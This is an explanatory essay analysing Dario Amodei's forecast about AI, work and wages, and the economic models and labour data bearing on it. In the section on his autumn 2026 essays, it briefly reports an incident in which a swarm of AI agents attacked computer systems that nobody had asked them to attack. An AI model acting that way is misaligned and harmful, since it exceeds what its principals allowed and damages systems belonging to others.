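# Dario Amodei's forecast for work and meaning in "Machines of Loving Grace"

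## What did Amodei forecast about work in October 2024?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He has a doctorate in biophysics and led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic in 2021. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on what the world might look like if very capable AI arrives and "everything goes right". Until then he had spoken in public far more about the dangers of AI. He explained in the essay that market forces seemed bound to deliver many of the benefits anyway, while the risks depended on what people did. He also noted that the head of an AI company who dwells on the benefits can sound like a propagandist. But he thought people needed something to hope for as well as something to fear.

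The essay covers five areas: physical health, mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and "Work and meaning". Amodei calls all of it guesswork and warns that any of it "could very easily be wrong". The section on work assumes that the other four areas have gone well. In that case, medicine has beaten most disease, poverty and inequality have shrunk, and liberal democracy has become the dominant form of government. The forecast therefore describes the working lives of people in a rich, healthy and decently governed world. If people lost their livelihoods because AI brought war or dictatorship, that would not refute the forecast, because the forecast would not apply.

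### Powerful AI

Amodei dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence", which he finds imprecise and loaded with science fiction, so he writes of "powerful AI" instead. He uses the term for a model, probably similar in form to today's large language models (the systems behind chatbots), that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can use everything that a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard and the internet, and it does so more skillfully than the most capable people. It can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification where a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory it could design such equipment for itself.

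Under Amodei's definition, the computers used to train the model can later run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or together. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". At those speeds, each million copies would match 10 to 100 million people at desk work, not counting nights and weekends. The workforce would be enormous but finite, and someone would still have to decide what it should work on.

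Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeated his definition of powerful AI almost word for word and still placed its arrival in the future. He did so again in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), where he wrote that another year or two of the existing trend would probably be enough. By his own account, the world he forecast had not yet begun by mid-2026.

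### The investor and his secretary

The economic part of the forecast rests on comparative advantage, an idea that economists developed in the early nineteenth century to explain trade between countries. Seven months before Amodei's essay, the economics blogger Noah Smith applied the idea to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024). His example, which he traces through Greg Mankiw's textbook to the economist Paul Samuelson, is a venture capitalist who types faster than almost anyone alive but still hires a secretary to draft his letters.

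Suppose the investor earns the firm $1,000 an hour by making deals, and the secretary could earn $25 an hour elsewhere. Typing the day's letters would take the investor one hour and the secretary two. The investor has an absolute advantage in typing because he does it faster, and he has one in making deals too. But if he types the letters, the firm loses $1,000 in deals, whereas if the secretary types them, the loss is $50 of other work. Economists call this loss the opportunity cost, meaning the value of the best alternative use of the same time or resource. The secretary's opportunity cost is lower, so the secretary has the comparative advantage in typing, despite being worse at it.

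Any wage between $25 and $500 an hour leaves both of them better off. Comparative advantage alone does not determine where in that range the wage will fall. That depends partly on what other work is available to the secretary.

The example also works only because there is one investor with limited hours in the day. If he could copy himself cheaply, he would have the copy do the typing. Smith's argument applies to AI only if AI has a similar limit, and most of the disagreement about Amodei's forecast is about whether such a limit will last.

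### Two questions from an objector

"Work and meaning" opens with an imagined objector who accepts that the new world is advanced and fair, but asks how people will find meaning when AI does everything, and how they will survive economically. Amodei finds this harder than anything in the earlier sections, though he says he is not necessarily more pessimistic about it. The difficulty is that the answer depends on how a whole society organises itself, which societies tend to work out slowly and without a central plan.

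Amodei compares us to hunter-gatherers, who might have thought life meaningless without the hunt and its religious rituals, and might have seen a well-fed technological society as devoid of purpose. They also could not easily have understood how a modern economy provides for everyone, or what use people could be in a mechanised one. The comparison is a good warning against trusting one's own imagination, but it is less effective as reassurance, because farming and industry both needed a lot of human labour and objectors want to know whether the next economy will too.

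Amodei's section on work and meaning is short, which he calls "a sign of a lack of clear answers" rather than of indifference. He thinks meaning comes mostly from human relationships, and that an activity can still be meaningful even if an AI could do it better. He considers the economic question harder than the question of meaning.

### The economic forecast, claim by claim

Amodei makes five claims about the economy in two dense paragraphs. They are worth separating because each depends on a different condition, and different evidence would count against each.

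Amodei expects that while AI is better than people at only 90% of a given job, the remaining 10% will expand until it employs almost everyone. If AI does nine hours of a ten-hour job, a person can finish ten such jobs in the time one used to take. Each hour of human work then supports ten times the output, which is why Amodei expects pay to rise. He also expects many new jobs that complement what AI does well, and thinks AI may in some ways level the playing field between workers. The reasoning resembles his treatment of science elsewhere in the essay, where he asks what becomes scarce once intelligence is plentiful. Just as an air force that runs out of planes gains little from more pilots, more AI adds little when the human work it depends on is scarce.

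Amodei's claim depends on a stated condition, that AI still falls short somewhere, and an unstated one about demand. If each worker produces ten times as much, the same number of people stay busy only if customers want ten times as much. If customers want only three times as much, the trade needs 30% of its former hours, and the other workers must find jobs elsewhere. One shrinking occupation would not refute the claim, because Amodei predicted work for almost everyone, not the survival of each trade. A lasting fall in employment or pay across the whole economy while AI still had obvious gaps would count heavily against it.

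(b) Amodei forecasts that even when AI is better at 100% of tasks, people will keep working if either AI stays inefficient or expensive at some of them, or people and AI run on meaningfully different resources. These conditions work differently. If AI is expensive, the theory of comparative advantage is hardly needed to explain why people still have work. If a person does a passable job for $50 and a machine does a better one for $500, plenty of customers will hire the person.

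The situation of the investor and his secretary resembles the case in which AI and humans use different resources. AI uses compute (computing capacity), and human brains do not. Smith gives a worked example in the 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. A certain amount of compute produces $1,000 of value if the AI uses it for a doctor's appointment, and $2,000 if the AI uses it for electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 in the same appointment, and could produce even less doing anything else. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, the total is $2,200. If they swap, the total is less than $1,200. So the human keeps the job, even though the AI is five times better at it.

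Amodei predicts higher pay only for the period when AI is still worse than humans at some tasks. Once AI is better at everything, he writes only that "the logic of comparative advantage continues to apply". This is a much weaker claim, because comparative advantage is compatible with a wide range of wages. Evidence against this weaker claim would be large numbers of people unable to find any paid work while compute was still scarce and AI still costly.

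(c) People will keep a relative advantage, and perhaps an absolute one, in the physical world "for a significant time". This follows fairly naturally from Amodei's definition of powerful AI, which gives it no body. But the same definition lets it run robots and perhaps design them, so the claim holds only while robots that can do ordinary manual work remain hard or expensive to build. By January 2026 Amodei was less sure, and worried that physical work would not keep people employed for long.

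(d) The human economy may continue to make sense "even a little past the point" at which powerful AI arrives. This is the only claim that he ties to an event. It follows from the previous two, since when powerful AI arrives, the number of copies will still be limited and most of them will be unable to do physical work. The forecast would prove too hopeful if mass unemployment set in before powerful AI or along with it, and "a little" would prove far too cautious if people were still in well-paid work decades afterwards. His use of "may" protects him somewhat in either case.

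(e) In the long run AI will become so broadly effective and so cheap that the earlier arguments no longer apply. Amodei concludes that the present economic system will then "no longer make sense" and that society will have to discuss how to organise a new one. He mentions a large universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone) as probably a small part of the answer, along with stranger possibilities such as an economy run by AI systems that pass resources on to people. The forecast requires AI to be both broadly effective and cheap, because people would still have work if it were brilliant but expensive, or cheap but with large gaps. The claim would look wrong if ordinary wages held up for years after AI became better and cheaper at nearly everything. Smith thinks this could well happen, because a richer world keeps finding more valuable uses for AI, so the opportunity cost of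 using it for lesser tasks keeps rising however abundant it becomes.

None of the five claims covers work that people specifically want a human to do. *What Will Remain for People to Do*, a paper on the limits of automation, includes tasks in which labour has a comparative advantage but not an absolute one, as Amodei does. It also includes tasks that people would prefer a human to do and tasks for which they want a human to exercise moral judgement. Amodei's closest remark in 2024 was that people might stay economically valuable in some way that the usual models do not predict.

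### Dates and numbers

Amodei gives no dates for the five claims, using phrases such as "in the short term" and "in the long run" instead. His only figures are the shares of work that AI does better (90%, and later 100%) and the 10% left to people. He uses them to illustrate an argument, not to report measurements. He does not say whether he means 90% of a job's tasks, its hours or its value, and these shares can differ a good deal.

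Amodei is bolder in the essay's section on poverty. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, and he describes a "dream scenario" of 20% annual economic growth in the developing world. The essay covers the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, but he doesn't say whether the long run for work falls within that period. A reader could take him to expect the present economy to end in the 2030s or several decades later.

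The claim about the remaining 10% is worth checking first, because AI already does parts of many jobs. Nobody can test the long-run claim until AI is both better and cheaper at almost everything.

### Being needed and having access

Amodei separates the problem of work from inequality. He worries that "most or all humans may not be able to contribute meaningfully" to an AI-driven economy. That could happen even if everyone had the best medicine and AI tools, because people might still have nothing to sell that anyone wanted to buy.

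Amodei discusses access to technology in his section on poverty, where he is fairly optimistic about rich countries. He argues that markets tend to lower the price of valuable inventions, as they did with mobile phones, and that voters will demand treatments that greatly improve their lives. He worries more about poor countries, especially those that have not yet industrialised, because automation may make it harder for them to do so.

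Neither the section on poverty nor the section on work and meaning discusses inequality of wealth in detail. In the section on poverty, Amodei describes inequality as a separate and apparently harder problem and says he will discuss it under work and meaning. There, he calls it a separate matter and refers readers back to the section on poverty. Apart from briefly mentioning a basic income and warning that "exploitative or dystopian directions" are possible, he does not return to the question of who would own the AI systems and collect what they earn.

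## How long can comparative advantage keep people in paid work?

### The last tenth of a job

Amodei expects that the last 10% of a job can employ almost everyone. Whether it can depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when a price falls by 1%.

In this invented example, AI does 90% of a job at no cost, wages stay fixed, and prices fall in step with costs. Each unit of output then needs a tenth of the human work and sells for a tenth of the old price. If the elasticity is e, customers buy 10^e times as much, so employment in the job is multiplied by 10^(e−1). Amodei also expects pay to rise, so the last column shows what happens if wages double and prices fall only to a fifth of the old price.

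| Elasticity (e) | Employment, wages fixed | Employment, wages doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 times the old level | 0.22 times |
| 1 | unchanged | 0.5 times |
| 1.5 | 3.2 times | 1.1 times |

When Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026, he appealed to the Jevons paradox, the finding that using a resource more efficiently can raise total demand for it. In the table this happens only when e is above 1. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed the point in 2026 with two economists, Alex Imas of the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, and Philip Trammell of the research group Epoch. Patel gave coal in industrial Britain as an example of strong demand, and food as an example of weak demand, because people stop eating when they've had enough. Software may be more like coal, but Imas said that economists don't have the data on consumer elasticities.

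Amodei's claim about "almost everyone" can hold without strong demand in every trade. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers end up spending about two-thirds less on the product. If they spend the money they save on other things that people make, it pays for about as many jobs as the trade has lost. The claim fails if they spend the savings on things that AI makes almost unaided, or if the displaced workers can't do the new jobs.

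In the illustration, with an elasticity of 1.5 and AI doing 99% of the job, the trade would employ ten times its original workforce, but it would need nobody once AI did 100%. Amodei now thinks AI may take over the last part of the job quickly, because developers collect the tasks that a model fails at and train the next model on them.

### What an hour of human work can cost

Once people are no longer necessary for any task, only a difference in opportunity costs keeps them in work. Smith's example shows why the human doctor keeps her job, but not how much she is paid.

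His numbers imply a limit on what the human doctor can charge. A unit of compute used as a doctor produces $1,000 of value, and the human produces $200. If the AI's medical work can be divided up, a fifth of a unit produces as much value as the human, so no patient will pay her more than that fifth costs. When a unit costs $2,000, its value in engineering, the limit is $400, which has no effect because the appointment is worth only $200. When a unit costs $50, she can't charge more than $10, even though she is as good a doctor as before and may still have the comparative advantage in medicine.

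Amodei and Smith therefore disagree about the future price of compute. Amodei expects AI to become too cheap for comparative advantage to protect people, while Smith expects a richer society to keep finding more valuable uses for it. In a society with an income of $10 million per person, he writes, the rich would not hesitate to pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

Smith is right that AI will always have an opportunity cost. But the price of compute depends on the most valuable job that doesn't yet have compute, which may be worth far less than the best job AI already does. If the engineering firms have all the compute they want, the next unit may go to a job worth $50. Smith's argument depends on valuable new uses appearing at least as fast as new compute.

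Trammell told Patel that one could restate Moore's law, the long fall in the cost of computing, as the value of computation halving every 18 months. But as Patel pointed out, an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had appeared and the world had much more compute. Smith would expect this, although the increase could also reflect a temporary shortage of chips.

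### The horses

Smith worries more about resources that people and AI both need. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but it did not save them when motor vehicles arrived. Their food had become cheaper, but they also needed urban land for stables and people to look after them, and that land and labor had more profitable uses. For humans, the equivalent resource is energy. If owners of AI can turn more energy into more AI without limit, they may bid up the price of energy until ordinary people can't afford fuel, manufactured goods or even food.

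Smith thinks governments would probably step in before that happened. He also doubts that energy is the main obstacle to making more compute, since the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little. But in his 2026 repost he favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

### Amodei's objections in 2026

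In January 2026, Amodei gave two reasons why comparative advantage might fail in practice. If AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny transaction costs could make trading with people not worthwhile, and human wages might be very low even if people still had something to offer.

The objection about wages holds only if AI is plentiful as well as productive. If AI is a thousand times as productive but very scarce, its price will be very high, and so will the limit on human pay.

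The objection about transaction costs is strongest when AI is scarce, because AI's time is most valuable then. Suppose an AI system produces a thousand times as much per minute as a person. If it spends 30 seconds explaining a task, it gives up as much output as the person produces in more than eight hours, so a task that would take the person less than a working day is not worth handing over. Patel made a similar point about future production lines designed for machines that think thousands of times faster than people. Trammell agreed, and added that a person doing the last tenth of a job might lower the speed or quality of the whole product.

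Even if both objections are correct, people could still trade with one another, as they did before AI. That possibility is important in the most thorough model of the question.

### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, published *We Won't be Missed* (2025) as a chapter for a conference volume on the economics of AI. He discloses in the paper that he has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. His main assumptions are that some finite amount of compute can do every kind of valuable work, including physical and social work, and that the supply of compute is limited at any moment but grows without end. He also assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. In the basic model, compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs.

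He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must keep expanding for the economy to keep growing, because otherwise its price would rise without limit. Restrepo suggests energy, food, logistics and science as likely examples. Accessory work, which the paper calls "supplementary", can stay at a fixed level without holding back growth. His examples include hospitality, crafts, customer support and perhaps the work of academic economists.

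The first result is that AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Restrepo's slides explain this with bread and wine. If AI made only bread and people made only wine, as the usual reading of comparative advantage suggests, the world would end up with a huge amount of bread and hardly any wine, because compute keeps growing and the number of people does not. If both goods are essential, wine becomes so valuable that it is worth using compute to make it as well. This is consistent with the theory of trade, in which a very large country may produce both goods and set their relative price.

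Once AI does all the bottleneck work, a worker is worth the compute that he or she saves. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the total supply of compute, H is the compute needed to reproduce everything the workforce does, and A is the output from one extra unit of compute. A worker whose most demanding task would take h units of compute earns A × h. People in accessory work that AI leaves alone earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise firms would automate their work. This is the same limit as the one on the doctor's fee.

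The labour share, the fraction of national income paid to workers, is H / (Q + H). Suppose the whole workforce is worth 100 units of compute (H = 100). When the economy has 100 units of compute (Q = 100), workers receive half of all income. When it has 9,900 units, they receive 1%, although their pay buys the same amount of goods. As Q grows without limit, the labour share tends to zero.

Restrepo's floor under wages depends on the assumption that A, the output added by each extra unit of compute, settles at a positive value. This holds because, in the model, the economy can always expand everything in proportion and people never tire of the extra output. Smith's argument depends on a similar assumption. The model also bears on Amodei's point about productivity. If every task took half as much compute, each unit of compute would produce twice as much and cost twice as much, and wages would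 stay the same. But workers would lose if AI improved mainly at the tasks they do best.

### Better off than before AI?

Restrepo also concludes that total wages will be at least as high as they were before AI. If they weren't, a representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce and earn what they did before. This is a good answer to the fear that wages must fall to nothing, but the zone needs land, energy and materials, and its members would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails when such resources are scarce, although he expects AI to help expand their supply.

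The result also concerns total wages and gives little information about any one person's. Restrepo describes two ways of reaching the end state. If compute is the constraint, AI takes over tasks gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If the constraint is knowing how to automate a task, firms adopt each advance at once, and workers' pay drops suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task that only they could do. Amodei's account of developers rapidly closing gaps in AI's abilities fits the second path better.

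The model gives no date, but Restrepo cites figures that suggest how much compute might have to grow. The world's computers had a peak capacity of about 10^21 operations per second, according to a 2023 estimate, and one human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18. On those figures, computing capacity would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million to match eight billion brains. AI may need far less compute than a brain for the same task, so the required growth could be much smaller.

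Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their *Discussion* of the paper, doubt that workers are sure to gain. They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no AI or computing at all, whereas today's workers would start from partial automation. They also question whether owners of AI with great political power would keep paying workers what their work is worth. They note that chip performance per dollar has improved more slowly in recent decades, so compute may not keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Slower growth would lengthen the period in which people are cheaper than machines. They cite an analysis of computer vision which found that, for many tasks machines could already do, human labour would remain cheaper for decades, even if automation costs halved every year.

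### Models with other endings

In one scenario in Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages collapse when automation is complete, because people lose the premium they earned as the only ones who could do the remaining tasks. Wages later recover, and grow ever faster, if AI also automates research. Korinek and Suh think fixed resources would probably slow this growth eventually, but their model does not combine automated research with fixed resources. Smith cites the paper and accepts that the switch to comparative advantage could cause a sudden, partial collapse in pay.

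*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one assumption in Restrepo's model by making at least one essential physical task impossible to automate. As a result, the labour share of income never reaches zero. The paper uses a formula for output that gives cognitive and physical work fixed shares of income. If physical work receives 30% and only people can do it, they keep that 30% however much cognitive work AI produces, and their wages grow with the economy. This supports Amodei's hope for physical work, but only until someone builds a robot that can do the essential task.

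*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is checking AI's work. In its account, companies that run far more AI agents than people can supervise will produce work that looks valuable but does damage, so people remain necessary to set goals, check results and take legal responsibility. As in the argument about physical work, wages stay up because people do something essential that AI can't. If AI learned to check work reliably and the law accepted its checks, the outcome would be closer to Restrepo's.

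### Work that people want a person to do

The three kinds of remaining work mentioned earlier were proposed by the economist Daniel Susskind, who calls them limits on automation: a general equilibrium limit (comparative advantage), a preference limit and a moral limit. Chess is an example of the preference limit. Computers have beaten the best players since 1997, yet the game has become more popular, because spectators want to watch people compete. Sentencing a criminal is an example of the moral limit.

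Susskind thinks all three could weaken. People who prefer a human doctor today may change their minds when the machine is much better. A moral objection to machine judges is secure only if people would still hold it no matter how much better the machine's judgments became.

Imas is more hopeful about preferences. In his 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, he argues that AI will make ordinary goods cheap and that people will spend the savings in a "relational sector", where the human provider is part of what they are buying. He cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of the historical movement of spending and jobs between sectors to rising incomes rather than changes in relative prices. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, compared with 21% for one made by AI.

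Education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, according to Imas. That number is an upper bound on today's relational work, because it includes many people whose customers may care only about the result. Imas told Patel that nobody yet has the data to say which jobs are relational. He claims that the labour share will stay well above zero, but not that it will stay at its current level.

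Amodei is less certain about the human touch than about the other objections to his forecast of job losses, but he doubts that it can provide work for nearly everyone. He writes that many people find it easier to talk to AI about personal problems than to a therapist. His sister, who had medical problems during a pregnancy, thought Claude had a better bedside manner than her doctors and was better at the diagnosis. One family's experience with his company's product is weak evidence about a whole economy, but it does suggest that some patients care more about being listened to than about whether the listener is human.

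In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), Trammell makes a stronger case against relying on these tastes. He begins with a model that supports Imas's position. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human-made goods at most 1. As machine-made goods multiply, each extra one adds less satisfaction, their prices collapse, and spending on human work rises towards 100% of income. So even a mild preference for human work could keep the labour share high.

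But the model has a fixed list of goods. Trammell suggests that an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and the share spent on singers stayed close to zero. AI will be able to invent new products too. It may also compete for people's time, since people can't spend the same evening at a human concert and on entertainment invented by AI. Trammell expects the labour share to fall towards zero for these reasons, though he thinks wages may still rise.

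The invention of new goods is a gap in Imas's argument, but the Mongolian example doesn't settle the matter. The answer depends more on how many people would still want a human teacher, nurse or carer if a machine did the job better, since these jobs make up far more of a modern economy than singing does. Performers are also a poor guide to ordinary pay. Restrepo notes that even if everyone came to treasure some form of art, only a few people would earn growing wages from it.

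### Having work and earning a living

Susskind warns that even if some tasks remain for people, there may not be enough demand for those tasks to keep everyone in well-paid work. In some of his earlier models, wages fall to zero as people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks.

Low wages need not make people poor if prices also fall. When compute costs $50 a unit, the doctor in Smith's example earns at most $10 an appointment, but $10 also buys her an AI appointment as good as the one she gives. If everything she needed became cheaper in the same way, she would be no worse off than when she charged $200. But her rent may not fall, and her food and heating may not either if data centres are competing for the same land and energy. If these cost her $60 a day and she sees five patients, she earns at most $50 for a full day's work and is at least $10 short.

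## Do his later warnings of job loss contradict the 2024 forecast, and what do the data show?

### What he said after 2024

In May 2025, seven months after *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei warned in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The article named technology, finance, law and consulting as the fields at risk. He said AI companies and governments should stop "sugar-coating" what was coming. He also described a possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows 10% a year, the budget is balanced and 20% of people don't have jobs.

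Amodei repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, though his discussion of the labour market leaves out the unemployment figure. He added that some readers had missed the time range and thought he was saying AI was already displacing jobs, which he agreed was probably not happening yet. Labour markets had recovered from every earlier technology, but he "would bet pretty strongly against" the same happening with AI.

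In May 2026 he returned to the argument that people can stay busy with the last 10% of a job once AI does the other 90%. At an Anthropic briefing in New York, he cited the Jevons paradox and Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slowest part of a system limits the speed of the whole. By this argument, the human part of a job is valuable because it is the slowest. He qualified this almost immediately, saying that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that a system under unusual strain can behave in strange ways. This was mostly a change of emphasis, since the January essay has the same 90% argument, as a stage before machines do nearly everything, though Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, took it as a change of story.

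A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that there was "a decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss despite everyone's efforts. He gave no figure. He said this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", because AI copies human cognition so broadly. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), released with the essay, also says that some displacement may be intrinsic and that the company cannot say how much.

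His autumn essays were mainly about dangers other than job loss. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists "serious economic disruption" among the risks of AI, but his two reasons for slowing down are AI's growing role in building its own successors and an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, none of which concerns employment.

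### Why AI might differ from farm machinery

In the January essay, Amodei explains his pessimism by comparing AI with the mechanisation of farming. Better ploughs first made farmers more productive. Seed drills and threshing machines then took over whole tasks, and farmers did more of what was left. Eventually tractors and combine harvesters did almost everything, and people moved to factories and later to offices. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and only a few per cent do now. Amodei gives four reasons why AI may not follow this pattern.

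One is the speed of AI progress. In two years, AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers, and people can't retrain that fast. Amodei accepts that speed alone would make the transition more painful but would not prevent an eventual recovery.

Amodei also points to AI's cognitive breadth. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, so if a technology disrupted only one of these fields, workers there could move to the other two. AI may disrupt all three at once. It may also be good at whatever new jobs appear, whereas tractors could not do the factory work that farmers moved into. This is why Amodei calls AI a "general labor substitute for humans".

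He also thinks AI is advancing from lower to higher levels of ability. Anthropic's models went from mediocre to strong to very strong at coding, and he sees the same progression starting in other office work. A worker can learn a new trade but can't easily become more intellectually able, so Amodei fears an "underclass" of people who are unemployed or very badly paid. In 2024 he hoped that AI might narrow the gaps between workers.

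The last reason is that developers quickly fill gaps in what AI can do. If a machine makes widgets but someone has to load the raw material, and loading takes 1% of the former effort, workers can stay busy by making 100 times as many widgets. But an AI developer can train the next model to do the loading too. Amodei's example is image generators, which drew hands with the wrong number of fingers until developers fixed the problem.

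Breadth and gap-filling are the reasons that could make job loss permanent, because they threaten new jobs as well as old ones. One way to measure this is the ratio of new tasks for workers to automated tasks. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated tasks in the United States from 1947 to 1987, and ran at about half that rate from 1987 to 2017. Amodei's argument implies that the ratio will fall towards zero. The earlier decline slightly supports his argument, but most of it happened before modern AI.

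Amodei answers two common objections. The first is that businesses will be slow to adopt AI. He agrees that some will take years, which is why he allowed up to five years for the effect on jobs even though he expected powerful AI much sooner. But he thinks start-ups will either help slow companies adopt it or replace them. The second is that people will move to physical work. He answers that machines already do much of it, that driving will follow, and that powerful AI will speed up the development of robots. Even if robots remain bad at physical work, the disruption would be very large, because about 62% of American workers are in knowledge occupations, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues.

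### Did the forecast change?

The case that Amodei's forecast changed is simple. In 2024 he expected comparative advantage to keep people relevant "in the short term", and he thought the last 10% of each job, the part left to humans, would employ almost everyone. In 2025 he warned that a fifth of people might be out of work, perhaps within a year or two. Powerful AI had not arrived by then, and he had expected the human economy to make sense until it did and for a little while after. The 2024 section on work contains no mention of a coming wave of unemployment.

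On one reading, Amodei's forecast didn't change, because the 2024 essay describes the labour market after it settles and the 2025 warning describes the years before. Unemployment can be very high while people are changing jobs, even if almost everyone has work afterwards. His long-run claim stayed the same, and in January 2026 he again wrote that in the end "AI will be able to do everything".

The dates also make the two forecasts easier to reconcile. If powerful AI arrived in 2027 and the human economy lasted only a little longer, 20% unemployment in 2029 would fit what he wrote in 2024. Unemployment that high would conflict with the 2024 forecast only if it came early in the window he gave in 2025.

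The second reading works for the long run but not for the short term, because Amodei himself wrote about what would happen "in the short term", which is when a painful transition would occur. It also doesn't fit well with his worry in June 2026 about lasting job loss. The simplest account is that he kept the same stages and shortened the middle one. In 2024 he didn't say when the period in which AI makes workers more valuable would end, but by 2026 he thought it might be too short for many of them to benefit.

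### Objections to the warnings

Some critics accused Amodei of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so any job a machine does is lost for good. But in his account of farming, displaced farmers found new work and the economy grew. He claims that AI will do the new work too. This avoids the fallacy, but makes his warning depend on AI becoming as general as he expects.

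In a model of the US economy built by Korinek and colleagues, who include Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, 10% growth and 20% unemployment can occur together. This combination also looks contradictory, because fast growth usually creates jobs and people without wages buy less. But in the model, AI takes over cognitive tasks, and the people who did them need time to find work in other occupations. The paper gives no probabilities for its three scenarios for 2030.

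| Scenario | GDP growth in 2030 | Unemployment, all workers | Unemployment, cognitive workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.4% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Substantial | 5.4% | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| Extreme | 15.4% | 11.9% | 17.9% |

The extreme scenario assumes that AI affects about half of today's cognitive work by 2030, does 90% of that work without a human, and creates no new tasks for people. It also assumes that knowledge workers find it about four times as hard to move into other occupations as past data suggest. Anthropic's guide says this would probably require AI that improves itself, and some economists who reviewed the paper thought the scenario was better read as a thought experiment. But Amodei wrote in September that AI had begun to improve itself across the industry.

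The model shows that slow job changes can produce high unemployment in a booming economy, but this is only a partial answer to the objection because the model leaves out the fall in spending when people lose their jobs. In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI, so owners of capital would have to buy or invest nearly all the extra output. If they didn't, growth would be lower and unemployment probably higher.

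A third objection is that the warnings serve Amodei's company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion, which is close to the annual output of the United States. Karpf was criticising Amodei's plan for slowing AI, but the point also applies to jobs, because a product that replaces labour in general is worth far more to investors than one that helps office workers work faster.

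Amodei told Axios that people who dismiss the warnings as hype should ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?" He also proposed a tax on AI companies' revenue, which he said was against his own economic interest. Lichtenberg suggested that the more hopeful tone of May 2026 might suit Anthropic too, because the company was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon and faced difficult regulatory questions. If both alarm and reassurance can serve the company, we can't tell from its interests which version is right, but they are a reason to check the forecast against independent data.

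### What the labour market shows

McCrory published an analysis in July 2026 that gives little support to the warning so far. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* that McCrory used official US data and found no rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude, relative to workers in less exposed jobs. The overall unemployment rate was 4.2% in June, there were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and employment among people of prime working age was near its highest level in decades. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year.

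McCrory also found no occupation in which Claude handles every task, and reported that people with more expertise get better results from it. This is close to what Amodei predicted in 2024 for the period when AI still has gaps. In radiology, for example, AI can already outperform doctors at parts of the job, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank, yet radiologists are busier and better paid than ever. Brookings warns that the larger risk may come later, when firms redesign whole processes around AI instead of giving chatbots to their staff.

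Unemployment rates by occupation can miss the people Amodei was most worried about. US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one doesn't count as an unemployed lawyer or analyst. If firms stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, McCrory's comparison will show little. He does report that hiring of young people in highly exposed jobs had slowed over the previous year.

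The best-known evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers. In the first version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall. The comparison allows for changes that affect a whole firm, such as a drop in sales, so a general slowdown at certain companies can't easily explain the fall among young workers.

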